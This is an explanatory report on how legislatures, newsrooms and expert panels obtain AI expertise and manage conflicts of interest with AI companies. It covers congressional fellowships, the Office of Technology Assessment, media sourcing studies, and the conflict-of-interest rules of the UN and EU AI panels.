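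*Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, Politico, December 2023) reported that the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) had placed six AI fellows with five senators and the Senate Banking Committee. AAAS said that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had supplied about 35 per cent of the fellowship's funding. Foundations, nonprofits and individuals gave the rest, including $150,000 from Horizon.

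The idea for the AI fellowships came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI. At a dinner in July 2023, he told the head of AAAS that Congress needed AI specialists before the next regular class of fellows arrived in September 2024. He then asked friends, many of whom ran technology companies, for money. The fellows started in October 2023.

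AAAS said the companies could not influence who became a fellow or which office each fellow joined, and the companies said they had played no part in those decisions. Mundie said he had acted on his own initiative. Even if all of this is true, someone with a role at OpenAI had suggested the programme, its subject and its timing. AAAS's main fellowship, which had placed more than 270 scientists and engineers that year, took no money from the five companies, so the AI cohort was an exception. It is unclear whether companies have paid for later AI fellows at AAAS.

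TechCongress places technologists with members of Congress and committees without relying on company money. Its first backer was Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, but by 2023 it relied on foundations such as Knight and Ford and refused corporate donations. Its founder, Travis Moore, had worked for a congressman and once had to ask a large technology company to explain a cybersecurity bill because nobody in Congress could. TechCongress looks for people with a general interest in technology and treats an applicant who wants to work only on AI as a warning sign. By the end of 2023 it had sent nearly 100 fellows to Congress, and Transformer reports that it was still placing them in 2026.

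The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation had two fellows whose positions were labeled as "presented by" Google and Facebook. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation called the labels "very problematic", though they did disclose who was paying.

Nobody has shown that a fellow changed a bill to suit a funder, but this would be very hard to show because the work is private and many people edit a bill. A more certain problem is that fellows leave. About two-thirds of TechCongress fellows wanted to stay in Congress, but fewer than a third could, mostly for lack of money. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute pointed out that Congress therefore keeps losing the knowledge it has just acquired. Some of those who leave will presumably look for work at technology companies.

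### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress used to employ its own technology experts. It created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to explain complex technologies to committees, and the office produced about 750 reports before Congress closed it in 1995.

An OTA study normally began with a request from the head of a committee. A board of twelve legislators, with equal numbers from each party, had to approve the work, which made it harder for either side to use the office against the other. OTA staff then gathered an advisory panel of people from industry, universities and elsewhere to comment, but wrote the report themselves. The requesting committee received the full text, and every member of Congress could read a summary. Some requests needed only a quick reaction, while a full study could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

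OTA usually set out several options and what each would probably do, without recommending one. During the debates on the Clean Air Act, for example, its staff modelled different provisions' effects for House and Senate committees. Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator who had served on the board, called OTA "one of the few truly neutral sources of information for the Congress", according to the Brennan Center.

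Congress closed OTA despite its neutrality. Republicans led by Newt Gingrich had won the House in 1994 on a promise of smaller government, and Congress's own budget was an easy place to start. Critics said that OTA's studies took too long and repeated work done elsewhere. Some conservatives had also distrusted the office since the 1980s, when it questioned whether President Reagan's missile defence plan would work. OTA cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta together spent slightly more than that on lobbying in 2025, though only part of that lobbying concerned AI.

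Other sources of in-house expertise also shrank. Between 1994 and 2015 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, lost nearly 35 per cent of its staff. The Congressional Research Service lost more than 27 per cent.

### The GAO's science team

In 2019 the GAO set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team to take over some of OTA's work. It grew from 49 people that year to 157 by August 2023. The team writes long assessments of new technologies and short explainers, answers technical questions from Congress and helps oversee federal science programmes.

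The team now has about as many staff as OTA had near the end, but it also has other duties. It produced 46 assessments and explainers between 2019 and 2022, while OTA averaged about 33 reports a year, though the comparison is rough because the figures cover different kinds of document. The team also has no board of legislators from both parties to choose its studies and defend them afterwards. Kosar calls it "better than nothing", though not a full replacement.

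Congress could reopen OTA without a new law, because in 1995 it cut the office's funding but left the original act in place. A House committee approved $6 million for the office in 2019, but Congress never appropriated it. Transformer's June 2026 article discusses revival only as a possibility, and no revival bill seems close to passing. Graves thinks an equivalent would now cost nearly $100 million a year. It would also have to work differently, because committees have less power than they did when OTA served them.

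The Brennan Center's cheaper proposal is to give the GAO team more money to run a hub that connects lawmakers with outside experts. The hub would screen those experts for conflicts of interest, much as federal agencies screen their advisory committees. That would help a congressional aide who needs a specialist within days and has no time to check who funds that person.

### The German office

Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, has had an Office of Technology Assessment, known as TAB, since 1990. Researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology run it under a contract that the Bundestag renews every few years. The Bundestag's research committee chooses the topics, and the parties try to agree on them, so TAB has some of the cross-party protection that the US OTA's board was meant to provide.

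Under the contract, TAB's staff have a scientific employer to return to and can call on colleagues at the institute, but they are further from members' daily work than an aide down the corridor. They are free of the company salaries and outside donors that cause concern in Washington, though most of the institute's money comes from German governments, which ties it to the state.

Transformer credits TAB with one of the world's first parliamentary studies of generative AI, about six months after ChatGPT's release. TAB could move quickly because it already had staff and a procedure when the subject became urgent. For the American Congress, the dinner at which Mundie proposed his fellowship was still months away. Britain's Parliament has a similar but smaller service, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, which writes short briefings.

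### How much in-house staff would help

Kosar accepts that a congressional office would not attract the leading experts, but he thinks well-informed staff could help members "understand what they're not being told". He used to work for the Congressional Research Service, so he knows the job well and may also be inclined to favor it.

The Brennan Center describes a case that supports him. Between 2005 and 2011, Congress spent nearly $1 billion on a "virtual fence" of sensors and cameras that Boeing was to build along the border. Boeing told Congress in 2007 that it would use proven technology. Signs of technical trouble had appeared by then, but nobody seems to have raised them in the hearings, and the government eventually cancelled the project. An analyst who was not a leading radar engineer could still have asked Boeing for its test results.

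The same kind of person could have helped at the Senate hearing in May 2025. When Altman said that vetting models before release would be disastrous, an analyst could have pointed out that the UK AI Security Institute can run and check its automated tests within a few weeks. Senators could then have asked whether he objected to a few weeks' delay or to something else, such as letting a regulator block a release. The analyst could also have reminded them that Altman had called for regulation when he testified in 2023.

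Congressional staff may also be more likely to listen to an in-house expert. The Brennan Center cites a study in which both parties' staff trusted the work of Congress's support agencies. Even staff with the strongest political views trusted it twice as much as work from outside groups on their own side. Outside evaluators may know more about the newest AI model but have trouble convincing the party that did not invite them.

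In-house experts would be less useful when the answer depends on unpublished facts. They could not have known from public evidence that outsiders' estimates of Claude's training compute were too high, or that OpenAI's pretraining loss had begun to fall faster. They would also have trouble keeping up, because a year-long study would describe models that companies had already replaced. An AI office would therefore need to rely less on long reports and more on the quick reactions that OTA also provided.

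They would not be completely independent either. Some would hope for company jobs, as staff at the government AI institutes may, and all would depend on the goodwill of the politicians they advise. In 2025 a House committee proposed cutting the GAO's budget by nearly half, although Congress eventually kept it level. Scientists who remember that Congress defunded OTA may hesitate to tell the majority party that a policy it favours won't work.

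Congressional committees can subpoena documents as well as witnesses, a power that METR, universities and journalists lack. An evaluator has to accept whatever access a company offers, while a Senate committee could demand the company's training figures and internal test results. A subpoena is much more useful if someone on the staff knows which figures to ask for and can recognise an incomplete answer, and the kind of staff Kosar has in mind could do both. But the staff cannot issue subpoenas themselves. Depending on the committee, they would need the agreement of its chair, its leaders from both parties or a majority of its members.

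## How newsrooms choose AI experts

A reporter may have only a few hours to find someone who can explain a new AI model. Unlike many legislative committees, a newsroom can't subpoena anyone and has no minority party to insist on a second witness. The public therefore hears from the experts reporters already know and can reach before the deadline.

### Which academics made the news

The most detailed study of these choices, *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (Brennen, Schulz and colleagues, 2019), was done for the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford. It came out three years before ChatGPT, so it is more useful as history than as a guide to today's coverage. The researchers used Google Scholar to find the 150 most cited AI academics in the UK and the 150 most cited in the US, then counted how often each name had appeared alongside AI terms in 114 news outlets since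 1980. They left out one British scholar for lack of reliable data and Alan Turing, who had hundreds of mentions, because he died in 1954.

The researchers counted scholars as affiliated with industry only if they clearly had a paid job at a for-profit company. Involvement in a small startup didn't count, nor did the company grants that many professors receive. Even by this narrow definition, 49 of the 299 scholars (16 per cent) had an affiliation. Those 49 received 64.8 per cent of the news mentions but only 18.3 per cent of the academic citations.

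The 49 scholars with company jobs received 64.8 per cent of all mentions, an average of about 1.32 per cent each. The other 250 shared 35.2 per cent, or about 0.14 per cent each. The average scholar with a company job was therefore mentioned about nine times as often as the average scholar without one. Brennen and colleagues' statistical model estimated a much larger difference.

| | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
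| Scholars with a company job | 20 of 149 | 29 of 150 |
| Their share of academic citations | 15.0% | 19.3% |
| Their share of news mentions | 56.6% | 71.9% |
| Mentions per scholar, relative to scholars without a company job | 8.4 times | 10.7 times |
| The same ratio in the model | 34.6 times | 20.6 times |
| Uncertainty range for the model's ratio | 11 to 108 | 9 to 48 |

The model compares scholars who are alike in citations, gender, field and years of research. If it had included only the company job, it would have given the simple ratios in the fourth row, so the increase must come from the other factors. Years of research could explain much of it. In the American data, each extra year went with about 8 per cent more mentions, or 2.2 times as many over ten years. If the scholars with company jobs were ten years younger on average, adjusting for that would multiply their simple ratio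 of 10.7 by 2.2, giving about 23. This is only a possible explanation, because the published figures don't give the two groups' ages.

The ranges in the last row, which come from the model's standard errors, are so wide because twelve scholars dominate the data. Each had more than 30 mentions, and together they received 64.1 per cent of the total. Nine of them had strong industry ties. The safest reading is that scholars with company jobs appeared roughly ten times as often as the others, and perhaps much more often in a fair comparison.

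A mention in the news doesn't always mean that a reporter asked for the person's expert opinion. The sample included Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, because his Google Scholar profile listed an academic email address. Newspapers would have covered him as the head of an important company even if no reporter had asked his opinion of anyone else's work. The researchers also recorded who had a company job in 2019 but counted mentions from the previous 39 years, so some "industry" mentions may date from before the scholar joined a company.

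Companies were hiring prominent academics, often letting them keep a university post, and Brennen and colleagues accept that fame may have led to the company jobs instead of the other way round. Both probably happened. For example, Google might hire a well-known professor, and its press office might then make her better known.

### Why reporters call the same people

Brennen and colleagues also interviewed 17 British technology journalists, who explained why reporters rely on the same few experts. Finding a new expert takes time, and the new person may be dull or impossible to quote. One journalist said reporters tend to stick for too long with someone who speaks well and has "a plausible manner". Some journalists at tabloids and online outlets also had to meet traffic targets, which made them prefer subjects that had drawn readers before.

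Company press offices take advantage of this. One journalist estimated receiving at least one email a day that mentioned AI. Some of the journalists strongly denied writing stories from press releases, but others said they did so regularly. Many universities lack comparable press offices, so reporters may never hear of a professor who has an interesting result but no company promoting it.

Some reporters also reuse quotes from other outlets' articles. A tabloid reporter said that rewriting a story around information someone else had gathered was close to stealing. An expert who gives one good interview can therefore be quoted in several newspapers she never spoke to, which makes her look like the obvious person to call next time. In Canada, the name of Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, appeared nearly 500 times in 344 news items.

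The pressure on reporters does not seem to have eased. In Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*, Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism at the University of North Carolina, said outlets cover each new release but rarely go back to find out whether the product worked. Felix Simon, a researcher at Oxford, said journalists still tend to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny. Reporters covering a launch need a quote that day, when the people who know the model best usually work for the company that made it.

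### A shortage of experts or a failure to call them

The 2019 figures suggest that reporters had plenty of independent academics to choose from. The news outlets had never mentioned 176 of the 299 scholars (59 per cent), although those 176 held more than half of the sample's citations in each country. At least 127 of these highly cited academics had no company job, because only 49 scholars in the whole sample did. The true number must be higher, since some of those 49 had received coverage.

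Not all of them would have been useful. The sample includes physicists and geneticists who use AI in their research, and some scholars don't like talking to reporters. Others may have had company grants. But several academics Brennen and colleagues interviewed were keen to talk to the public. Kate Devlin of King's College London said she wanted to correct myths about AI, and David Hogg of the University of Leeds said he wanted to explain its limits.

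Today the answer depends more on what the reporter wants to know. Hundreds of academics can explain how a chatbot works, why it makes things up or whether a study of AI in schools is any good. If a newspaper quotes only company staff on such questions, it hasn't called the right people. But very few outsiders can check a company's claim about an unreleased model, and even professors may only be able to offer informed guesses. Companies shared more of the important information in 2019, so the old figures probably understate how hard it is to find outsiders who can check such claims.

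### Counts of everyone quoted

A year before the study of academics, Brennen and Nielsen examined eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets for *An Industry-Led Debate*, and found that 33 per cent of the sources came from industry and 17 per cent from academia. The Reuters Institute's press release for the study, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, gives the industry figure as a third of articles instead of sources, which is a different claim because one article can quote several people. It also reports that nearly 60 per cent of the articles were about new products, announcements and initiatives from industry, and that 12 per cent mentioned Elon Musk.

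In a more recent study, *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) found a higher figure for *The New York Times*. Of the people quoted in its AI articles from January to March 2024, 67 per cent worked in commercial technology. The rest included academics, officials and campaigners. The newspaper also tended to call company staff "AI experts" while describing a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert".

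The two studies cover different countries, newspapers and years, so the comparison with the British figure of 33 per cent doesn't show that company influence has doubled. Barakat doesn't give the number of articles, and three months at one newspaper is a small sample. The count also groups a chief executive defending his company in a lawsuit with an engineer explaining how a rival's model works. Reporters have to quote the executive, but they could replace the engineer with an independent expert.

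*Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?* found a more even balance in German coverage. In articles about ChatGPT and similar tools in ten German newspapers between November 2022 and April 2024, scientists and businesspeople were the two largest groups, though some of the scientists may have had company ties of their own.

Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) provide the best evidence on whether the choice of sources affects a story. In *Disappointment or hype?*, they analysed 208 articles about AI in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* from July 2021 to June 2022. They checked whether each person quoted had a stake in the AI product under discussion, not only whether that person worked for a company. A university researcher talking about her own system counted as having a stake.

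| People quoted | Articles | Mainly about benefits | Mainly about costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

A quarter of the articles relied entirely on people with a stake in the product. When reporters also quoted someone without a stake, the share of mainly positive articles was 25 percentage points lower. The kind of story may explain part of the difference, since articles about product launches are likely to be positive and to involve the product's makers, while reports on biased software are not. The last row also includes articles that quoted nobody, such as some opinion pieces.

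Reporters can be critical even when they quote only people with a stake in the technology. Of such articles, 38 per cent in the *New York Times* were mainly about drawbacks, compared with 7 per cent in *The Wall Street Journal*. The *Times* journalists had added their own criticism. Journalists can do this well if they understand the technology, but otherwise they will need to call someone who does.

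AI coverage relies heavily on company sources, but not all of it is positive. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes a review of 30 studies, most of which found largely positive coverage. But the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports on a study that found newspapers in the US, the Netherlands and Brazil were more critical between 2020 and 2023 than researchers had assumed. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) found that North American news puts unusual stress on AI's dangers, largely because news there is more negative in general. Alarming stories can also rely on company sources, as when a chief executive warns that his own product will put people out of work.

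### Who pays for AI reporters

Some newsrooms get reporters who understand AI at little cost through the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit launched in 2022 that pays early-career journalists to work at outlets such as Bloomberg, *Time*, the *Guardian* and NBC News. The programme grew from 7 fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*.

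Tarbell's largest donor is Coefficient Giving. The Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund have each given it between $100,000 and $1 million. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and some of the other donors' money comes from people with stakes in AI companies. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* also lists several individual donors, including Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who used to work at OpenAI.

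*AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that OpenAI complained privately to NBC News in late 2025 about a Tarbell fellow. The fellow had reported that OpenAI was making legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. The story included the Future of Life Institute, which helped fund Tarbell and so the fellow's salary. NBC then added a note about the connection.

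OpenAI was right that readers should have known this from the start. But Tani reported that the company objected to who had paid for the story, not to the reporting. Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, said OpenAI was attacking the reporters because it had no answer to the facts. He also said Tarbell never chooses stories or angles. People at Bloomberg, NBC and Vox Media said fellows answer to the newsroom's editors.

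The Washington Examiner found that AI safety and regulation were among the most common subjects of the 2025 fellows' articles, along with deepfakes, chatbots that might encourage self-harm, and data centres' energy use. It took this as a sign of the donors' influence. This is weak evidence without a comparison with other AI reporters, since those subjects were widely covered anyway. The fellows also wrote some positive stories, and Tani noted that some of their work was critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

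The donors' influence on which experts the fellows call could matter more than their influence on what the fellows cover. A young reporter who learns about AI through a programme backed by Coefficient Giving will probably meet researchers from other groups that it funds, and may call them first when she needs a quote. Nobody seems to have checked whether this happens, though it would be fairly easy to compare the people whom fellows quote with those quoted by colleagues who cover the same companies.

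Tarbell also publishes Transformer, which described Congress's shortage of staff who understand AI. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* names Coefficient Giving as its main funder and says that funders don't choose or review stories. Staff may not own shares in the companies they cover or in funds that specialise in AI, though they may own broad index funds. A reporter whose spouse works for an AI company may not cover that company and must disclose the tie when writing about its competitors.

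These rules are stricter on shares than those of some evaluators, but they have two gaps. Transformer does not disclose friendships. It also promises to disclose its connection when it writes about a funder or interviews a funder's employee, but not when it writes about another group with the same funder. For example, when it listed the Horizon Institute among programmes that place experts in Congress, the policy did not require it to mention that Coefficient Giving had also funded Horizon.

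It's hard to find someone who has no connection to these arrangements to judge them. Semafor, which published Tani's article, had briefly taken on a Tarbell fellow itself. A leading thinker on ethics in nonprofit media declined to give Tani an opinion because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

### Newsrooms' deals with AI companies

AI companies also pay news organisations, sometimes far more than a fellow's salary. In licensing deals, a publisher lets a company use its articles to train models or answer users' questions. The Associated Press, the *Financial Times*, *The Atlantic*, Vox Media, the *Guardian* and *The Washington Post* have signed deals with OpenAI. News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, signed one in 2024 that the *Journal* valued at more than $250 million over five years.

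A publisher with such a deal has a reason to want it renewed, and may also want the company's products to send it more readers. IPPR's *ChatGPT draws more on GB News, Al Jazeera, and Marie Claire* (2026) found that the *Guardian* was among the three news sources ChatGPT used most. It also found that AI companies pay some outlets and their tools prioritise them, while leaving out others that block access.

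Not all of the ties encourage friendly coverage. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles without permission, and in 2025 it licensed its work to Amazon, a large investor in OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Its reporters don't negotiate licensing deals, but readers of a *Times* article comparing OpenAI and Anthropic should know about both the lawsuit and the Amazon deal.

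There is little evidence that the deals have changed what reporters write or whom they call. *The Atlantic* published an editor's criticism of its agreement with OpenAI under the headline "A Devil's Bargain". Politico ran its story about AI fellows in Congress funded by OpenAI and other companies about ten days before its owner, Axel Springer, announced a deal with OpenAI. These examples show that a deal doesn't always prevent criticism, but nobody can count the stories editors quietly decided not to pursue.

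The companies also give money to local news. In 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft committed $5 million in grants and $5 million in credits to a project at the Lenfest Institute, which supports local journalism. Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024) reported that newspapers including *The Seattle Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* would each receive $500,000 to hire an AI specialist for two years. According to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026), OpenAI later promised the American Journalism Project another $5 million, plus $3 million in credits, over two years. OpenAI has also given Axios money for newsrooms in four cities.

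The specialists build tools for the newsroom and don't report on AI. But they may be the only people there who understand it, so a reporter with a technical question is likely to ask them first. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation that joined the same programme, said the Lenfest Institute and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation funded its two specialists. That makes them somewhat more independent of OpenAI and Microsoft, though both companies still support the programme as a whole.

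Foundation donations can create a less obvious tie. The *Guardian* published a series on AI's effects on jobs and power with money from Omidyar Network, the eBay founder's philanthropic organisation. Omidyar Network (2024) had announced that it and two other foundations had bought just under 50,000 Anthropic shares. The *Guardian* added a note about the shares only later, according to *The Guardian’s funding relationship with liberal group Omidyar raises conflict of interest* (2026), an article in BizPac Review, a conservative site that has its own reasons to dislike the newspaper. In the note, the *Guardian* said that it keeps its funders away from editorial decisions, but it did not give the size of the holding.

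Vox's Future Perfect section sets a better example by disclosing its ties to AI companies. Its stories about these companies have carried a two-sentence note that Vox Media has a deal with OpenAI and that a donor to the section was an early investor in Anthropic.

### Finding experts for reporters

Newsrooms can also get help finding experts. The UK Science Media Centre, which opened in London in 2002, collects comments from scientists on the day's news and sends them to reporters. It asks each scientist to declare relevant interests and publishes the answers with the comments. Australia, New Zealand, Germany and Spain have similar centres, and in the US a free service called SciLine puts reporters in touch with scientists.

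This deals with several of the problems the British journalists described. A reporter on a deadline gets usable quotes from people she has never met, including academics whose universities have small press offices. She also sees their ties before she chooses whom to quote, when she can still call someone else. Disclosure after publication is less useful, because readers can only decide how far to discount what the expert said.

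But the declarations help only if they are complete and the reporter acts on them. The scientists fill them in themselves, and social media researchers often left company ties out of theirs. Reporters also don't have to print the declarations, so a reader may see only a name and a university. Critics of the London centre have objected to its company donors and argued that ready-made quotes discourage reporters from finding their own sources. The centre limits how much most donors can give, so that none of them has much control over it.

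In 2008, the American medical journalists Jeanne Lenzer and Shannon Brownlee announced in the *BMJ*, a medical journal, that they had compiled a list of about 100 medical experts without industry ties for other reporters to use. They had already reported that the host and all three guests of a public radio programme about antidepressants had undisclosed financial ties to the drugs' makers, and they wanted to help other reporters avoid this problem.

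To join the list, experts had to state that they had taken no money from drug or device companies in the previous five years. Lenzer and Brownlee relied mainly on these statements, because the US had no national record of payments to doctors at the time. It has since created one, Open Payments, so a reporter can now check an American doctor's claim within minutes. The requirement covered only money, so an expert with strong opinions about a drug could still be on the list.

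HealthNewsReview.org, a website that graded medical journalism, later hosted the list for reporters, and Lenzer also posted it on her own website. HealthNewsReview.org lost its main funding at the end of 2018 and stopped publishing regularly. A list like this needs constant updating because experts change jobs, accept consulting fees or retire.

There seems to be no list of AI experts without ties to AI companies. Directories such as the annual list of 100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics are meant to widen the range of people reporters call, and they do not screen out experts with company ties. Reporters can check an expert's CV or an institute's list of donors, but they often do not have time.

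There would probably be enough people to fill such a list. CSET's minimum estimate is about 900 American professors. If 72 per cent of them had taken company funding, as in Abdalla and colleagues' sample, about 250 would never have taken any. A rule that counted only the past five years, like Lenzer and Brownlee's, would let in more. This is a rough estimate based on one branch of AI, and some of the 250 would own shares or have other ties.

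A list of AI experts would need more information than the medical one. Reporters would want to know which recent models each expert had tested. They would also need to know about the expert's shares, free computing credits and employer's donors. No public database like Open Payments lists these financial ties. The compiler would need funding to check the entries at least once a year. Tarbell already has the contacts to do this, but it would then be vouching for the independence of researchers who share its donors.

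## Getting independent advice from experts who have ties

Even an up-to-date list of AI experts without ties to AI companies or their funders would leave out almost everyone who has studied an unreleased model. A legislature that wants to hear from those people has to accept their ties and organise how they give advice so that the ties don't decide the outcome.

### Whether a group can be more independent than its members

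A panel can correct its members' errors if they err in different directions. Suppose several experts estimate how many weeks it takes to test a new model properly, and the panel reports the average. Each expert has a personal error, b, and they all share another error, s. With n experts, the panel's answer is wrong by:

s + (b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ) / n

Suppose the right answer is ten weeks. Two panel members who own AI shares say six, two who run testing firms say fourteen, and the average is right. Then suppose all four also need the companies' permission to see the next model, and each lowers their answer by two weeks to stay on good terms. The average falls to eight, and adding forty more people in the same position would leave it at eight.

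Members with ties can reverse the result of a vote. Suppose the ten members without ties on a panel of 15 reject a proposal by six to four. If the other five have the same tie and all vote for it, it passes by nine to six. Something similar happened with two of the painkillers that the FDA's advisers considered in 2005.

A group has some protection that a single adviser lacks, because its members have to defend their claims to colleagues who know enough to object, and they can publish a dissent. But even a panel made up entirely of independent scientists can lose its independence if a government chooses its questions or edits its summary.

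### Exclusion, balance and advice without a vote

The simplest design is to exclude every expert with a tie. The EU's food safety authority (EFSA) comes close to this. Its *Trusted science* describes unconditional restrictions on experts who work for the food industry or invest in it. Exclusion works only if enough people without ties understand the subject. That is reasonable to assume for a food additive, which a university laboratory can buy and test. Exclusion would fail for a panel asked how fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, because members without ties would have no evidence to assess.

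Another approach is to choose experts whose ties oppose each other. US law has long required federal advisory committees to be fairly balanced in the points of view they represent. Balancing ties works if they bias members in different directions by roughly equal amounts, and if whoever picks the members knows about them. A panel with one scientist from OpenAI, one from Anthropic, a sceptical professor and an evaluator would look balanced, but its members' ties might not offset each other on every question. If a legislature asked it whether companies should have to give outsiders permanent access to their models, the two employees would have the same interest, and the professor and the evaluator might both be waiting for permission to test the next release.

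The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, lets experts with conflicts of interest contribute as non-voting "invited specialists". They can share their knowledge with the working group, but they can't chair it, draft its interpretation of the cancer data or take part in the final evaluation. The agency has to assume that ties do the most harm in the final judgement, and that the other members can spot bias in the evidence the specialists present.

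The second assumption is risky with AI. If an Anthropic scientist tells a panel that an internal test went well, the voting members may have nothing to compare that claim with. In the experiments with jars of coins, people did not discount biased advice enough even when they knew about the bias.

Denying a vote to experts with ties doesn't end arguments about their influence either. Christopher Portier worked part-time for an environmental group, so he attended IARC's 2015 meeting on the weedkiller glyphosate as an invited specialist, without a vote. IARC classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic, and soon afterwards Portier became a paid consultant to law firms suing over it. Critics still use his role in the meeting to attack the classification.

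For most questions about AI, it seems sensible for experts with ties to give evidence and answer questions, and for people without ties to draw the conclusions. The people drawing the conclusions would need to know enough to ask for the failed tests as well as the successful ones.

### How established bodies handle scarce experts

A 1997 law requires the US National Academies to try to avoid appointing anyone with a relevant conflict of interest to a committee that advises the government. They can appoint such a person if they decide that the conflict is unavoidable and promptly disclose it to the public. They also publish the names of proposed members so that outsiders can object.

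If the Academies wanted a committee on automated AI research, they would first have to look for an expert in the subject who had no stake in a frontier AI company. If they found nobody, they could appoint an Anthropic engineer and publicly disclose her conflict of interest. Unlike an invited specialist at IARC, she would be a full member and help write the conclusions.

The rule protects the public only if the Academies recognise the conflict. In 2017 Sheldon Krimsky and the journalist Tim Schwab reported that 6 of the 20 members of an Academies committee on genetically engineered crops had financial conflicts that its report did not disclose. The Academies replied that every member had complied with their policy, and that Krimsky and Schwab were using their own definition of a conflict.

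Federal agencies use waivers to get advice from experts who have financial ties. A scientist on a federal advisory committee usually counts as a temporary government employee, so the criminal law against working on matters that affect one's own shares applies to her. After reviewing her finances, the official who appoints her can waive that law by certifying in writing that the need for her services outweighs the potential conflict. Anyone can ask for a copy of the waiver.

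An agency can also appoint someone as the "representative" of an industry. The conflict law doesn't apply to representatives, because they are expected to argue for their side. In 2004 the GAO found that some agencies were using this label for people whose independent judgement they wanted, which spared those people the usual checks. A federal AI committee could do the same with a company's chief scientist.

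Waivers are easy to justify if nobody else can do the job, and the FDA has tested whether anyone else can. In 2007 Eastern Research Group, a consultancy, looked for possible replacements for committee members with conflicts. Members who had needed waivers tended to have stronger expert records than those who had not, and many of the outsiders who could match them also seemed to have company ties. The consultancy doubted that the FDA could create equally expert committees without conflicts.

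Congress told the FDA that year to cut its rate of waivers by a quarter over five years. Susan Wood, a former FDA official, and Jillian Mador reported in 2013 that the agency had stayed well below the limit. Congress had dropped the limit by then, after complaints that the rules made seats hard to fill. The FDA could evidently hold most of its meetings with far fewer conflicted members than it once thought it needed. Whether the replacements gave equally good advice is less clear, because nobody seems to have compared the two groups' judgements over time.

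Experts with ties may be easier to replace in AI than in medicine. A heart specialist's knowledge takes decades to acquire, so the FDA can't quickly produce another one. Many of the scarce experts in AI are scarce because a company has shown them information that outsiders can't see. A competent machine-learning professor could probably make sense of a company's internal test results within weeks if the company had to let her see them. Before granting a waiver to a company scientist, a legislature could therefore ask whether it needs that scientist or only the documents she has read.

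### The rules of the international AI panels

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to give all governments summaries of research on AI's opportunities and risks. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General holds an open call for candidates and recommends 40 people, whom the Assembly appoints for three years. No more than two members may have the same nationality or affiliation, and UN employees can't serve.

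Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that may affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. An earlier draft by the United Nations (2025) only encouraged disclosure, but it explicitly covered potential and perceived conflicts as well as actual ones. The final resolution does not bar anyone for having a conflict, require the UN to publish the disclosures, or mention recusal.

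In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explained that these gaps exist because governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. Governments widely agreed that the panel should be independent of big technology companies, but four of its 40 members have their main jobs at such companies in the US. One member is Joelle Barral, a senior director at Google DeepMind, according to Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026).

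According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people applied, or about 65 for each seat. Under a rule like the National Academies', the UN would have had trouble arguing that appointing company employees was unavoidable. If it wanted their inside knowledge, it could have called them as witnesses.

State ties also drew an objection. Ukraine abstained when the Assembly voted on the members, and its representative complained that Russia's nominee managed a leading state-owned bank, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The limit of two members per country keeps any one government from dominating the panel, but it doesn't make members independent of their governments.

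The EU's scientific panel has stricter rules. It advises the AI Office on enforcing the AI Act, and the Commission appointed its first 60 members in June 2026. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members, throughout their two-year term, from working for a provider of AI systems or models, or having a contract with one, in a way that could affect their independence. They must declare anything that others might reasonably see as compromising them, including relevant circumstances of close family members.

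| | UN panel | EU panel |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 40 | 60 |
| Who appoints them | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | European Commission |
| Company employees | Allowed | Barred if the job could affect their independence |
| Declarations of interest | Required, with no duty to publish | Published with each member's CV |
| Recusal | Not in the founding resolution | Commission considers conflicts when it assigns tasks |
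| Company information | No power to demand it | Members can ask the AI Office to obtain it |

Much depends on how the Commission interprets "could affect". Under the AI Act, a university that develops an AI system and puts it into service is a provider, so a literal ban on providers' employees would exclude many professors. But the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* shows that most of the members are academics. The same flexibility might let in a professor with a small company contract. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties argued in its *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) that the panel should avoid any appearance of a conflict of interest.

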